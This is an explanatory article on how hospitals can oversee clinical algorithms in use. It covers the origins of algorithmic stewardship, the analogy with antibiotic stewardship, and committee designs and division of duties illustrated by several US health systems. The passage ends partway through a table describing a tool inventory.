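# Algorithmic stewardship in medicine: how clinicians, patients, ethicists, regulators and data scientists can share the oversight of AI in use

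## What algorithmic stewardship is and where the idea came from

Algorithmic stewardship is a hospital or health system's continuing oversight of the algorithms it uses in patient care, to keep them safe, effective and fair. Three researchers in California proposed the idea in October 2020 in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, arguing that health systems should supervise algorithms much as they already supervise antibiotics.

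Most of the debate concerns clinical AI, which is software that learns from data, or generates text or images, and that clinicians use to care for patients. A risk score uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and history to estimate the probability of a bad event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and alerts the ward when that probability passes a threshold. An image reader marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan, or moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. A note-writing tool turns a recording of a consultation into a draft for the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs.

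These tools go wrong in different ways. A risk score can raise a false alarm or miss a patient who is in danger. A note-writing tool can insert a fluent but false sentence, which engineers call a hallucination. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, an article from a US trade union with members in health care, attributes hallucinations to the fact that these models learn by guessing the next word of a text.

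### Why approval before use is not enough

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some of this software before sale. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that the agency has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for imaging. Clearance does not necessarily require proof that patients do better. It also does not cover documentation software, scheduling algorithms or the systems that decide whether an insurer will pay for a treatment. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that many clinical decision-support systems are also outside the FDA's reach. It adds that a sepsis algorithm can be updated every week and a generative model can change daily, so the version researchers tested may no longer exist by the time a conventional trial ends.

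Even if nobody alters the software, it can perform well in one hospital and badly in the next. Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 patients in the hospital where its manufacturer built it, and 50 of them develop sepsis. The score flags 40 of those 50, and also 95 of the 950 who do not develop it.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients who have the condition whom the tool flags: here 40 out of 50, or 80%.
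- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: here 40 out of 135, or about 30%.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the events happen: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should develop sepsis.

Now suppose a second hospital starts using the same score, and only 10 of its 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The score distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who don't as well as before, so it flags 8 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990. Sensitivity is still 80%, but positive predictive value has dropped to 8 out of 107, or 7.5%. Nurses answer about thirteen alarms for each real case, compared with three or four in the first hospital. If the score still gives these patients an average risk of 5% when 1% fall ill, its calibration has failed too, even though the manufacturer's published figures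 were correct.

What a model learns in training also varies between hospitals. Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026) point out in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* that a model from an academic centre with aggressive sepsis protocols learns different signals from one trained on a community hospital's records. Better record-keeping would not remove the difference, because both sets of records are accurate.

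A tool's performance can change over time, as it can from place to place. This is called drift, and it happens when patients, practice or data have changed since the manufacturer built or tested the tool. For example, a score might count an order for a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign that somebody is worried. Once the hospital orders the test for every admission, the order no longer indicates worry, and only measurements on the hospital's own recent patients will show the resulting loss in performance.

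### The proposal of 2020

Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020), in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, proposed that health systems create programmes to ensure that clinicians use AI and machine learning safely, effectively and fairly, and that diverse patient populations benefit. These would be standing programmes, like antibiotic stewardship committees. The article is a two-page Viewpoint, *JAMA*'s format for opinion pieces.

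The Viewpoint's scope is wider than its title suggests. Its abstract defines algorithms as computer-implementable instructions for specific tasks and includes simple rule-based ones. A formula built into the record system years ago would therefore fall under the programme, even if nobody thinks of it as AI. That seems right, since a fixed formula can lose its calibration when the patient population changes, just as a machine-learning model can.

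Li and Wang (2021) discussed the subject in a letter to *JAMA* the following February, *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care*. The letter's bibliographic record also lists the interests that the three Viewpoint authors disclosed. Part of Eaneff's support came from Johnson & Johnson. Obermeyer held equity in two companies, Berkeley Data Ventures and LookDeep Health. Butte reported many consultancies and small shareholdings, including ties to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These ties don't refute the proposal, but they suggest it could be difficult to carry out, because people who know enough about clinical AI to oversee it may well have a stake in it, and hospitals recruit from the same pool.

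Later papers specify who should take part. *Algor-ethics*, a 2024 paper on critical care, calls for technologists, ethicists, regulators and healthcare professionals to define the programme together, and recommends that each institution adapt it to its data quality, infrastructure and digital culture. *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* (2026) puts endocrinologists, ophthalmologists, data scientists and ethicists on one team that reviews performance, audits for bias and updates the models with new data. More recent work, such as Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, turns to infrastructure and risk management.

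The term has since broadened. The Viewpoint placed its programmes inside health systems, whereas the critical-care paper extends stewardship to the training and validation of models and the diabetes paper extends it to their development. This broader scope makes sense for tools that a hospital builds itself. A hospital that buys its tools can ask how they were trained, but it can hardly oversee work the manufacturer finished before the sale.

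### How far the comparison with antibiotics carries

Algorithmic stewardship is modelled on antibiotic stewardship, an established practice with a basis in law. A federal rule of September 2019 requires an antibiotic stewardship programme in every acute-care hospital that participates in Medicare or Medicaid, the US public insurance schemes, according to ASM's *CMS Final Rule on Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the hospital's governing body appoints the programme's leader on the advice of the medical staff and pharmacy leadership, and the programme must coordinate with infection control, quality improvement, the medical staff, nursing and pharmacy. *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2026), from the US public health agency CDC, reports that a physician and a pharmacist led the programme jointly in 64% of US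 hospitals in 2021, and that nearly 95% of hospitals met all seven of the agency's core elements. CDC also directs hospitals to guidance on how nurses and microbiology staff can contribute.

Most of that structure would transfer to algorithms, including a board-appointed leader, protected duties in a job description, and a seat for each service the work affects. Staffing is harder because a hospital may have nobody who can check a model's calibration. Hospitals already employed pharmacists when antibiotic stewardship began, and CDC still makes an exception for small rural hospitals, some of which have none.

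CDC identifies preauthorization and prospective audit and feedback as the two most effective antibiotic stewardship interventions. Under preauthorization, a doctor must get the stewardship team's approval before prescribing certain antibiotics. Under prospective audit and feedback, the doctor prescribes freely, and the team reviews the case soon afterwards and advises a change if needed. Both apply to a single prescription for a single patient. A risk score runs on everybody once the hospital switches it on, so the hospital instead decides whether to have it, for which wards and at what alarm threshold. Those decisions look more like setting a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs it agrees to stock. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, uses the term "AI formulary". It reserves the pharmacist comparison for someone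 at the bedside who would check that clinicians apply the outputs properly.

Jenkins and Tamma (2021), in *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, argue that the two antibiotic interventions place responsibility for good prescribing on the stewardship team when it belongs with the prescriber. Copying these interventions for algorithms probably carries a greater risk, because a doctor who knows that a committee has approved a tool has one more reason to accept its output without enough scrutiny, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

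The evidence on whether antibiotic programmes work is unusually good. Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 systematic review by Peter Davey and colleagues, gathered 221 studies up to January 2015, including 58 randomised trials. It mainly compared hospital inpatients whose doctors received some intervention with inpatients whose doctors received none.

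| Outcome | Result with the intervention | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment in line with prescribing policy | 58% of patients, against 43% | 29 trials, 23,394 patients | High |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 1.95 days shorter, from 11.0 days | 14 trials, 3,318 patients | High |
| Deaths | 11% in both groups | 28 trials, 15,827 patients | Moderate |
| Length of hospital stay | 1.12 days shorter | 15 trials, 3,834 patients | Moderate |
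| *Clostridium difficile* infections | Median 48.6% lower | 7 studies | Very low |
| Resistant gram-negative bacteria | Median 12.9% lower; middle half of studies from 35.3% lower to 25.2% higher | 11 studies | Very low |

The reviewers rated 62% of the trials at high risk of bias, but the main results barely changed when they included only the sound trials. Antibiotic stewardship programmes therefore change what doctors do, apparently without increasing deaths. Much of their purpose is to limit resistance, but the studies' results on resistance vary too widely to support a conclusion. Proving that algorithmic stewardship improves patient outcomes will probably take at least as long as it has for antibiotic stewardship.

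The trials tested interventions on prescribers, not committees, and only 31% of the interventions in the randomised trials covered a whole hospital. Rules that restrict prescribing worked, as did advice and feedback, and adding advice to the rules made them work better. Cochrane's *Support for health professionals reduces unnecessary use of antibiotics in hospitals* reports that only 10% of the interventions used the most effective techniques, which were goal-setting, feedback and action planning. One trial and six other studies raised concerns that restriction led to late treatment and a breakdown of trust between infection specialists and ward teams, though the reviewers had low certainty about this. If anything, the analogy supports a stewardship group that reports figures back to the people who use the tools, and it gives little support to a group that meets to approve them.

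*Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy*, a systematic review, describes the two later INSPIRE trials, which compared routine antibiotic stewardship with a bundle of measures that included computer prompts at the moment of ordering. The bundle reduced days of treatment with extended-spectrum antibiotics by 28.4% in pneumonia and 17.4% in urinary tract infection, with no significant difference in safety. The algorithm behind the prompts improved on routine stewardship, but an algorithmic stewardship group would also have to monitor it.

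The comparison with antibiotic stewardship is weakest on measurement. Every antibiotic order records the drug, patient, prescriber and time, so a hospital can count its antibiotic use from records it already keeps. CDC asks hospitals to submit these counts to a national network and to send reports to prescribers at least once a year. A risk score has no prescriber and is calculated in the background, and the patient's record might not show whether a nurse saw it, believed it or acted on it. A stewardship group has to arrange for that information to be logged before it can measure anything comparable.

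Antibiotic programmes also have a clear aim, which is to reduce improper use. According to Cochrane, hospital doctors prescribe antibiotics improperly in about half of cases, often to patients who need none, and their prescribing can be judged against a written policy. With an algorithm, neither more use nor less is better in itself, because staff can do harm by ignoring an accurate alarm or by obeying a false one. Antibiotic resistance is a fair counterpart to drift, since the drug stays the same while the bacteria around it change, but a software update can change the algorithm itself, which has no parallel in antibiotics.

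### Algorithmovigilance, data stewardship and model stewardship

At about the same time, Peter Embí, then head of the Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation in Indianapolis, drew a second analogy from medicines. He coined "algorithmovigilance" after pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for adverse effects. In a panel discussion reported by Healthcare Innovation, he recalled that the word arose at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, when somebody asked how health systems would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. His first definition covered only systematic monitoring for expected and unexpected health effects. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) gives a later, broader definition, the scientific methods and activities for the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention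 of adverse effects" of algorithms in health care. Embí (2024) repeated this definition to a federal advisory committee.

Algorithmovigilance is thus a set of methods, including those for detecting that a tool harms patients, while algorithmic stewardship is a programme whose leaders decide whether to restrict the tool or switch it off. The two also work at different scales. Embí argued by analogy with drugs that even trials with thousands of patients miss some adverse events, which are found only by tracking the drug in general use. By the same reasoning, a single hospital is unlikely to notice a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, however diligent its stewardship group, so vigilance over algorithms will need combined reports from many hospitals.

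Data stewardship is older than either. Rozenblit and colleagues trace it to two US frameworks of 2007, one from the American Medical Informatics Association and one from the committee that advises the federal health department on health statistics. Both covered the use of patient records beyond direct care, for research, quality measurement or commerce, and set out principles such as accountability, transparency, data quality and a "chain of trust" between those who pass data on. A hospital could follow all these principles and still use a bad algorithm, because they govern how data are handled and provide little guidance on the predictions that clinicians receive.

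Rozenblit and colleagues want to close that gap with what they call model stewardship. They argue that a conventional study of patient records ends in findings with clear bounds, whereas training produces a lasting model that a company can sell anywhere, with the original hospital's practices built in. They set four minimum requirements: documentation of where the training data came from, validation across institutions before anyone uses the model outside its original setting, monitoring for drift as clinical practice changes, and accountability throughout the model's life. Their article is a commentary that has not been peer reviewed and has no data of its own. They claim that all four requirements are technically feasible, largely because similar protocols exist in other regulated fields.

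Monitoring is the only one of the four that a hospital could do alone under the 2020 proposal. The manufacturer has the information about the training data, and validation across institutions requires several hospitals. Rozenblit and colleagues ask who the steward is when five health systems supply data for a model that fifty then use. Under the 2020 proposal, each of the fifty would oversee only its own use, so no one would be responsible for the model itself.

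## Setting up the group: members, powers and division of work

Each hospital that uses a shared model needs people who decide whether it should run on that hospital's patients, even if fifty hospitals share the model and nobody is its steward. Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) gave that job to health systems. Cosgriff and colleagues (2020) proposed a hospital department of clinical AI, which would make the work a medical specialty. Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022), in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, adopted both ideas and added a separate check on the department. *Algor-ethics* gives the department a wider remit, including building algorithms. Joyce and colleagues divide the work between two teams under one stewardship group, the standing body that hospitals often call an AI governance committee.

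| Proposal | Parties it names | Tasks it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Eaneff and colleagues (2020) | Health systems | Create standing programmes that keep the use of algorithms safe, effective and fair |
| Cosgriff and colleagues (2020) | Specialists in a clinical AI department | Evaluate tools prospectively, deploy them, monitor them and recalibrate them |
| Panch and colleagues (2022) | Clinical AI specialists | Answer for deployment; train clinicians and data scientists |
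| | A separate oversight body | Check local adjustments and revisions of models |
| | Patient representatives | Share responsibility with clinicians and hospitals |
| | National regulators | Review only the uses with the highest risk or national scale |
| *Algor-ethics* (2024) | Technologists, ethicists, regulators, healthcare professionals | Define the stewardship programme together |
| | A clinical AI department | Identify problems, develop algorithms, evaluate their use and performance |
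| Joyce and colleagues (2026) | Stewardship group | Set the rules, keep the inventory, settle who answers for what |
| | Governance team | Review each tool and the plan for running it |
| | Deployment team | Test the tool, write the risk and monitoring plans, train users |
| | Manufacturers | Disclose known risks, limitations and updates |

Of the three later proposals, only that of Panch and colleagues gives patients a share of the responsibility, but it gives their representatives no specific task. *Algor-ethics* leaves patients off its list of collaborators, although one of its principles is that the patient's priority should become the algorithm's priority. This may be partly because patients in intensive care, the paper's setting, often can't take part in decisions, but former patients and relatives could. Joyce and colleagues put patients on neither team, but in their proposal patients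 may report harm and should be able to find out which tools the hospital uses.

The *Algor-ethics* list also includes regulators, which is a little odd because a hospital can't appoint a regulator to its own committee. In practice, a compliance officer or lawyer would probably have to represent the rules.

### A department, a new committee or an existing one

The advantages of a department are that it has a head, a budget and staff for whom the work is their main job, and that ward staff know whom to call. Panch and colleagues distinguish the department's work from clinical informatics, the existing specialty in health records and decision support, which they describe as concerned more with fixed rules than with models that people keep revising. They want the new specialists to be ultimately accountable for deployment.

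The specialty has to exist first, and Panch and colleagues make this one of five preconditions for their scheme. The others are a framework for accountability, open data, registries of the patients on whom an algorithm has been used, and public engagement. The team concedes that the scheme is not feasible yet. Its seven members drew up the list through informal discussion, and one of them, Leo Anthony Celi, had also co-written the original department proposal.

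Hospitals that wanted oversight sooner have used committees and review processes. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a white paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox from Duke University's health policy institute, draws on a working group of six US health systems and on interviews with others. Some systems had added AI to their existing software review and taught the reviewers what to ask. Others had built a separate process for AI, and a third group split the review between the old process and a new one. The choice didn't consistently depend on how much money a system had, although poorer systems may be more likely to retrain their existing reviewers.

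Using an existing body saves work because lawyers and security staff already examine every software contract, so they don't need a second review process. But reviewers of ordinary software are used to products that behave consistently over time, and drift and calibration are new to them. Parker and colleagues accept that such a body may need an extra reviewer with technical knowledge of AI.

Bryan Health, a US health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, has placed AI review inside its IT processes. A workgroup of leaders first decides whether a proposed tool needs full review. If it does, five smaller groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) each complete their own 12-question assessment. The workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile and gives it to the people who will install the tool. When Joyce and colleagues wrote, Bryan Health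 was still defining its criteria for monitoring tools after installation. This may be a common weakness of putting AI review inside IT processes, because a process developed for purchasing tends to end once the tool is bought.

Rob Allen, chief executive of the 33-hospital system Intermountain Health, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating an AI committee, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, an American Hospital Association (AHA) report on a panel at its leadership summit. Below the board, teams drawn from several functions aim to take an idea to a decision within 30 days. Including AI in the charters gives it the board's attention, which US regulation requires for antibiotic stewardship. The risk is that each committee knows about only some of the tools, and nobody notices when two tools page the same nurse.

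Parker and colleagues conclude that governance structures can differ a great deal and still be effective. However, they relied on health systems' reports of their own processes and did not compare results for patients. Their working group also included Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Kaiser Permanente, which can afford almost any structure. It is safer to conclude that no structure has yet been shown to work better than another. They also recommend that executives decide what kinds of AI the organisation wants and that the stewardship group only judge individual tools. This division would suit any structure, and a group that also had to deliver the AI strategy would find it harder to turn a tool down.

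### Central and devolved decisions

A single committee can review consistently, but it can also become slow. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, told Becker's Hospital Review that one committee can become a choke point for new tools and that a large system has to be more nimble. Emory encourages its clinical specialties and other functional areas to set up their own AI governance. They send a decision upwards when it meets one of these triggers:

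- the tool acts autonomously with patients;
- it behaves as an agent, carrying out steps by itself;
- somebody involved has a conflict of interest;
- somebody is using AI without authorisation.

Safdar argues that specialists know what they need and will decide well if they know what needs a second look. This is persuasive for a tool that serves one specialty, since a cardiologist can judge better than a central committee whether software that measures heart chambers is useful.

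The four triggers have gaps, however. A sepsis score that alerts nurses on every ward could avoid all four, because it doesn't deal with patients directly and isn't an agent, yet a badly chosen threshold could harm many people. The score also belongs to no single specialty. Unauthorised use is a weak trigger because the department that would have to report it is the one doing it. A fifth trigger for any tool that influences urgent treatment, or that runs in more than one department, would close much of the gap.

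Most small health systems in the study by Parker and colleagues centralised their assessments, as did those with little AI expertise. Practice varied among very large systems. In some, a central team wrote detailed recommendations and each region made its own decision. Others reviewed law and privacy centrally and left performance and clinical fit to the sites. Others kept central control of software that everyone uses, but not of individual departments' tools. Splitting the work by type of question makes sense because a legal question, such as whether a contract allows the manufacturer to reuse patient data, has the same answer throughout a system. Performance has to be checked locally because the same score can raise far more false alarms in one hospital than in another.

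### Advice, refusal and the power to stop a tool

Health systems also differ in who makes the final decision. Parker and colleagues found that in some, the manager whose budget pays for the tool decides, using the review as guidance. In others, the review team or a larger governance group decides, and in still others, senior executives decide, alone or jointly. An advisory group may recommend against a tool because of particular risks, only for executives to declare it a priority. The group then has to work with the manufacturer or the tool's internal sponsor to reduce those risks. This sometimes produces a safer tool, but it also means the group must later judge a tool it helped to build.

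CommonSpirit Health, a system with 150 hospitals, has a committee that can reject proposed uses of AI. Its 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. The committee had turned down 17 proposed uses by the time Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, described it at the AHA summit. In one case, the committee dropped the vendor of an AI scribe, or note-writing tool, during a contract renegotiation because the vendor couldn't meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data.

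This is good evidence that a hospital committee can refuse a company, but weaker evidence that it catches unsafe tools, because the dispute was about data and Barchi didn't say how many of the 17 refusals concerned clinical performance. CommonSpirit had 260 AI tools in use at the time, but the number of proposals isn't given, so it's unclear whether 17 refusals is strict or lenient. A customer with 150 hospitals also has more leverage over a vendor than one with a single site.

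Refusing a tool can also harm patients, if it would have helped them. Barchi acknowledges this in an odd way, with a dashboard that shows, next to the AI figures, that 120 people died in North American hospital car parks and garages last year. The number is meant to remind leaders that risk is everywhere. The committee would learn more about its own decisions from a record of what later happened at other hospitals with the tools it refused.

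Vetoing a tool before purchase is also easier than stopping one already in use. Once nurses have worked with an alert for a year, turning it off changes how they watch their patients. Joyce and colleagues therefore want each deployment team to propose, before the tool goes into use, the safety thresholds that would trigger action, a plan for pausing the tool and a substitute way of working while it is off. The group can then follow a plan it has already approved instead of having to argue for a shutdown during an incident, against people who have come to depend on the tool.

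### Keeping the reviewers apart from the people who run the tool

The deployment team puts one tool into use and runs it from day to day. In Joyce and colleagues' scheme, it needs someone who knows the clinical work the tool will affect, often the person who asked for the tool, and someone who knows the software. For a bought tool, some hospitals give the technical role to a member of the IT staff. The team defines the tool's purpose, assesses its risks, supplies test results from local patients where it can, and proposes how to monitor it. A separate governance team then questions the plan, asks for changes and reports to the stewardship group. Joyce and colleagues want the two teams to share no members, "if possible".

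The case for separation is the same as the case against letting researchers approve their own studies. People who have spent a year bringing in a tool want it to succeed, and may have promised savings, so they will tend to read an ambiguous result generously. Panch and colleagues would pair the clinical AI department with an oversight role modelled on institutional review boards, the committees that protect people in medical research. Those boards approve a study for a limited time and scope, and Panch and colleagues want oversight of a model to continue in the same way throughout its life.

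Other arrangements give up independent evaluation. The clinical AI department in *Algor-ethics* would lead innovation, develop algorithms and also evaluate their performance. At Intermountain, according to the AHA, the same teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own areas, which is probably one reason they can aim for 30 days. That speed may well justify the arrangement for a scheduling tool, but for a tool that affects treatment, an independent check is a small burden compared with the risk of being falsely reassured for a year.

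Separate teams are harder to staff in a small hospital. One clinical and one technical member on each team means four people, two of whom must understand how a model can fail. Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people in total. Some of these teams concentrated on the developer's reported performance, IT integration, privacy and law, and judged local performance from staff impressions during a pilot or from a review after the model was in use. If only one person can read a calibration plot, the hospital must choose which team that person joins, because the teams cannot share members.

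A small hospital's data scientist seems better placed reviewing a tool than running it. An IT analyst can maintain the connection to the record system and pass on the manufacturer's notices. The manufacturer has reason to help with that work, but nobody has a comparable reason to help the hospital find the tool's faults. Two small hospitals could also review each other's tools if a contract allowed them to exchange results. If neither arrangement is possible, the hospital should at least record the name of anyone who both ran and reviewed a tool, so that a later investigator knows which judgements nobody else checked.

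### ABCDS Oversight at Duke

Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, at Duke Health in North Carolina, is one of the better-documented stewardship groups. Its members described it in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in May 2022. The group was then overseeing 52 algorithms, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. It has a main committee and three specialised subcommittees, which give feedback to the teams that present their models for review.

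Michael Pencina, vice dean for data science at the medical school, and Eric Poon, chief health information officer of the health system, chair the committee jointly. Nicoleta Economou directs the programme. The joint chair matters at a university hospital because researchers in the medical school build models that the health system's wards use, and a chair from only one of the two would have little say over the other.

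At Duke, review begins while a team is developing its model and continues through validation, introduction on the wards and for as long as the model is in use. Duke can start this early because it develops many of its own algorithms. A hospital that buys all its algorithms joins the process much later.

By 2026 the programme had spread its responsibilities more widely. Joyce and colleagues report that each AI tool at Duke now has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment. If staff report a safety event that may involve AI, the two owners investigate it with a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance programme, neither of whom runs the tool. The owners then carry out any remedy agreed in the review.

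Economou also co-wrote both Duke white papers on governance, which Duke AI Health and the Duke Endowment funded. Hospitals that follow the two-team model are therefore copying something close to Duke's practice, in a form that other health systems have commented on. That is a reasonable way to develop a template, but agreement between the white papers and Duke's own account shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

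### Unclear responsibilities in European hospitals

*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when nobody has divided the work. The study draws on interviews with 55 people, including clinicians, hospital managers, lawyers, IT staff and developers, at five sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland between November 2023 and April 2024. It is part of the EU-funded project CAIDX (Clinical AI-based Diagnostics).

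Legal, IT security and data protection staff all strongly influenced whether a tool went ahead, but often nobody was clearly responsible for the whole process. People in the same hospital had different ideas of how it bought software, and even those who had taken part in a purchase found it hard to reconstruct the steps. A radiologist who had worked at one hospital for years called the process "a bit of a jungle". Projects often depended on one enthusiastic doctor and a sympathetic colleague in IT, and when junior doctors on temporary contracts left, they took their knowledge with them.

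The interviews also show that responsibility for checking the tools is unclear. A radiologist assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked" by somebody responsible. Goerss and colleagues think that current certification rules fit AI poorly and make users responsible for quality control without their knowing it. Many doctors believe that the hospital or the manufacturer has already done it. If the hospital relies on the certificate, the check may never happen.

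Hospitals left clinicians out to protect their time, and the resulting tools missed basic needs. Inviting clinicians didn't always solve the problem. One company director said that the people who came to discuss AI were department heads and researchers with time to spare, while the emergency doctors who would use the tool every day stayed at work. A stewardship group could easily repeat this mistake by filling its clinical seats with whoever is free. Paying for cover so that a ward nurse can attend would help more than another open invitation.

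The formal analysis covers only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock in Germany, and one researcher did the coding. Partners at the other sites compared the results with their own notes. Participants were recruited by word of mouth among people connected to AI projects, so the results don't show how common these problems are. They probably don't exaggerate the problems, though, since hospital staff less involved in AI projects are unlikely to find the process clearer.

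Goerss and colleagues recommend organisational charts, written procedures and defined responsibilities "without gaps and overlaps". They also recommend that each clinical department name one doctor, ideally a senior one, to be responsible for IT. They favour central innovation offices, which have worked well at the project's Danish and Swedish hospitals and can stop a project from getting lost between departments. Because such an office exists to get new technology into use, it belongs on the deployment side, and somebody else would still need to review its projects.

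### The doctors' claim to oversight

US doctors have their own candidate for the reviewing role, the organised medical staff. This is the body of doctors who practise at a hospital, whether as employees, contractors or independents, and it governs itself under its own bylaws. Oklahoma's doctors raised the subject with the American Medical Association's (AMA) section for these bodies in AMA's *Augmented Intelligence and Organized Medical Staff* (2024). "Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred term for software that assists people and does not replace them. AMA policy now holds that the medical staff should take part from the outset in choosing, developing and introducing hospital AI. The reason, quoted in HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted*, is the medical staff's "primacy in overseeing safety of patient care".

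In April 2026 Matthew Gold, a physician, asked the section to go further. His resolution, *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), would have the American Medical Association recommend that medical staffs hold regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting. Gold bases the proposal on the meetings that departments already hold to assess care and safety. Doctors know how to run them, and the discussion starts with what happened to patients, which a committee that sees only accuracy figures might miss.

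The section's reference committee, which hears testimony and suggests changes, found universally strong support for the idea. But it objected to prescribing a method and to giving doctors another meeting, especially as many hospitals already had AI committees that were presumably starting on the same work. The AMA's *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026) proposed deleting the meetings and recommending "physician reviews of all augmented intelligence recommendations that impact patient care", which each hospital could arrange as it chose.

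The amendment removes the meeting but still requires review of all recommendations, which is harder to achieve. A deterioration score that updates every hour for 300 inpatients produces 7,200 results a day. Even if only alarms count as recommendations, 20 a day from one tool make about 600 a month. A hospital could satisfy the wording by counting the doctor's reaction at the bedside as the review, but the requirement would then add nothing to what doctors already do. The hospital could feasibly review every death and unplanned transfer to intensive care, plus a random sample of the other alarms and of the patients who triggered none, and would probably learn more.

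In June the section sent the resolution straight to the House of Delegates, the AMA's policymaking body (AMA, *2026 OMSS Annual Meeting highlights*, 2026). This put the resolution up for debate but did not make it AMA policy. According to the AMA, the House also adopted principles at the same annual meeting under which AI assists but does not decide, and physician oversight is essential wherever AI is used in patient care.

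Doctors have a strong claim to seats and real decision-making power, because they answer for the treatment and may face liability if they follow a bad recommendation. Giving them sole control is harder to defend. On many wards the nurse receives the alarm first and decides whether to call anybody, so a group made up only of doctors would hear about ignored alarms secondhand. Most doctors also have no training in measuring a model's performance. Under another part of AMA policy, which Gold's resolution reproduces, institutions should not use AI whose risks exceed their ability to mitigate them. By that principle, a hospital should not use a tool if neither its medical staff nor anyone else there can evaluate it.

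### One alert, task by task

Joyce and colleagues assign most of the tasks before a tool goes live to the deployment team, and the governance team reviews them. They leave each hospital to name the individuals and decide which team does the work after the tool goes live. Suppose a 300-bed hospital buys an alert that estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating every hour and pages the nurse in charge when the risk passes a threshold. The tool owner, the named person who answers for the alert, is the doctor who leads the rapid-response team, which goes to patients who suddenly get worse. An IT analyst is the technology owner. The stewardship group has a chair, a data scientist, a nurse, a doctor from another department and a patient member. They could divide the work as follows.

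| Task | Does it | Answers for it | Consulted | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose, wards and excluded patients | Tool owner, senior ward nurse | Tool owner | Ward staff, patient member | Manufacturer |
| Write the risk, monitoring and shutdown plans | Tool owner, technology owner | Tool owner | Safety office, manufacturer | Stewardship group |
| Carry out a silent run, in which no clinician sees the results | Technology owner | Tool owner | Data scientist, manufacturer | Ward managers |
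| Choose the alarm threshold | Tool owner, senior ward nurse | Tool owner | Data scientist, rapid-response team | Stewardship group |
| Check the test results and plans | Data scientist, nurse and doctor from the stewardship group | Chair | Tool owner, manufacturer | Medical and nursing directors |
| Approve, refuse or return the proposal | Stewardship group | Chair | Medical and nursing directors | Wards, manufacturer |
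| Train the users | Nurse educator | Tool owner | Ward managers | Stewardship group |
| Respond to an alarm | Nurse in charge, rapid-response team | Patient's senior doctor | Bedside nurse | Patient or family, if treatment changes |
| Measure performance each month | Technology owner | Tool owner | Data scientist | Stewardship group, wards |
| Investigate a safety event | Safety office, clinical reviewer from the stewardship group | Head of patient safety | Both owners, manufacturer | Patient or family, chair |
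| Assess an update from the manufacturer | Technology owner | Tool owner | Manufacturer, data scientist | Ward staff |
| Pause the alert in an emergency | IT staff on call | Tool owner or named deputy | Rapid-response team on duty | Wards, chair, manufacturer |
| Restart or withdraw the alert | Stewardship group | Chair | Tool owner, ward nurses | Wards, manufacturer |
| Replace an owner who leaves | Medical director's office | Chair | Remaining owner | Wards, manufacturer |

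Each task has one accountable person, even when several people do the work. Most of the hospitals in the CAIDX interviews would have struggled to name that person. The tool owner is accountable for preparing and running the alert, and the chair is accountable for approving its launch, so the doctor who wanted the alert never approves it.

Monthly measurement is the most debatable entry, because it happens after the start and either team could do it. Here the deployment team does it, because it has the data and can act quickly, but this means the team assesses its own work. As a safeguard, the data scientist could recalculate the figures from the raw records twice a year, which would take little effort.

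The powers to pause and restart an alert are deliberately held by different people. If an alert is paging nurses about the wrong patients at three in the morning, a deputy has to be able to turn it off without finding a quorum. The wards then go back to the manual observation scores in the shutdown plan. Restarting can wait until the stewardship group has seen what went wrong, as long as those scores are a safe substitute. The group should have tested that on the wards before it approved the alert.

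## Listing the tools and measuring how they perform in use

The deterioration alert in the 300-bed hospital now has an owner, reviewers and a plan for switching it off. Before the alert pages anyone, the hospital needs to know how well it works on local patients, and afterwards it needs to notice if that changes. The hospital needs to do the same for every other tool it has, including any the stewardship group doesn't know about, so the first step is to list them all.

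### The inventory

Joyce and colleagues recommend a single searchable inventory of clinical AI tools, with compulsory registration. The inventory should state each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and the person accountable for it. Health systems that already keep inventories often add the manufacturer, data inputs, version, approval status, known risks and monitoring arrangements. The entry for the deterioration alert might look like this.

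| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
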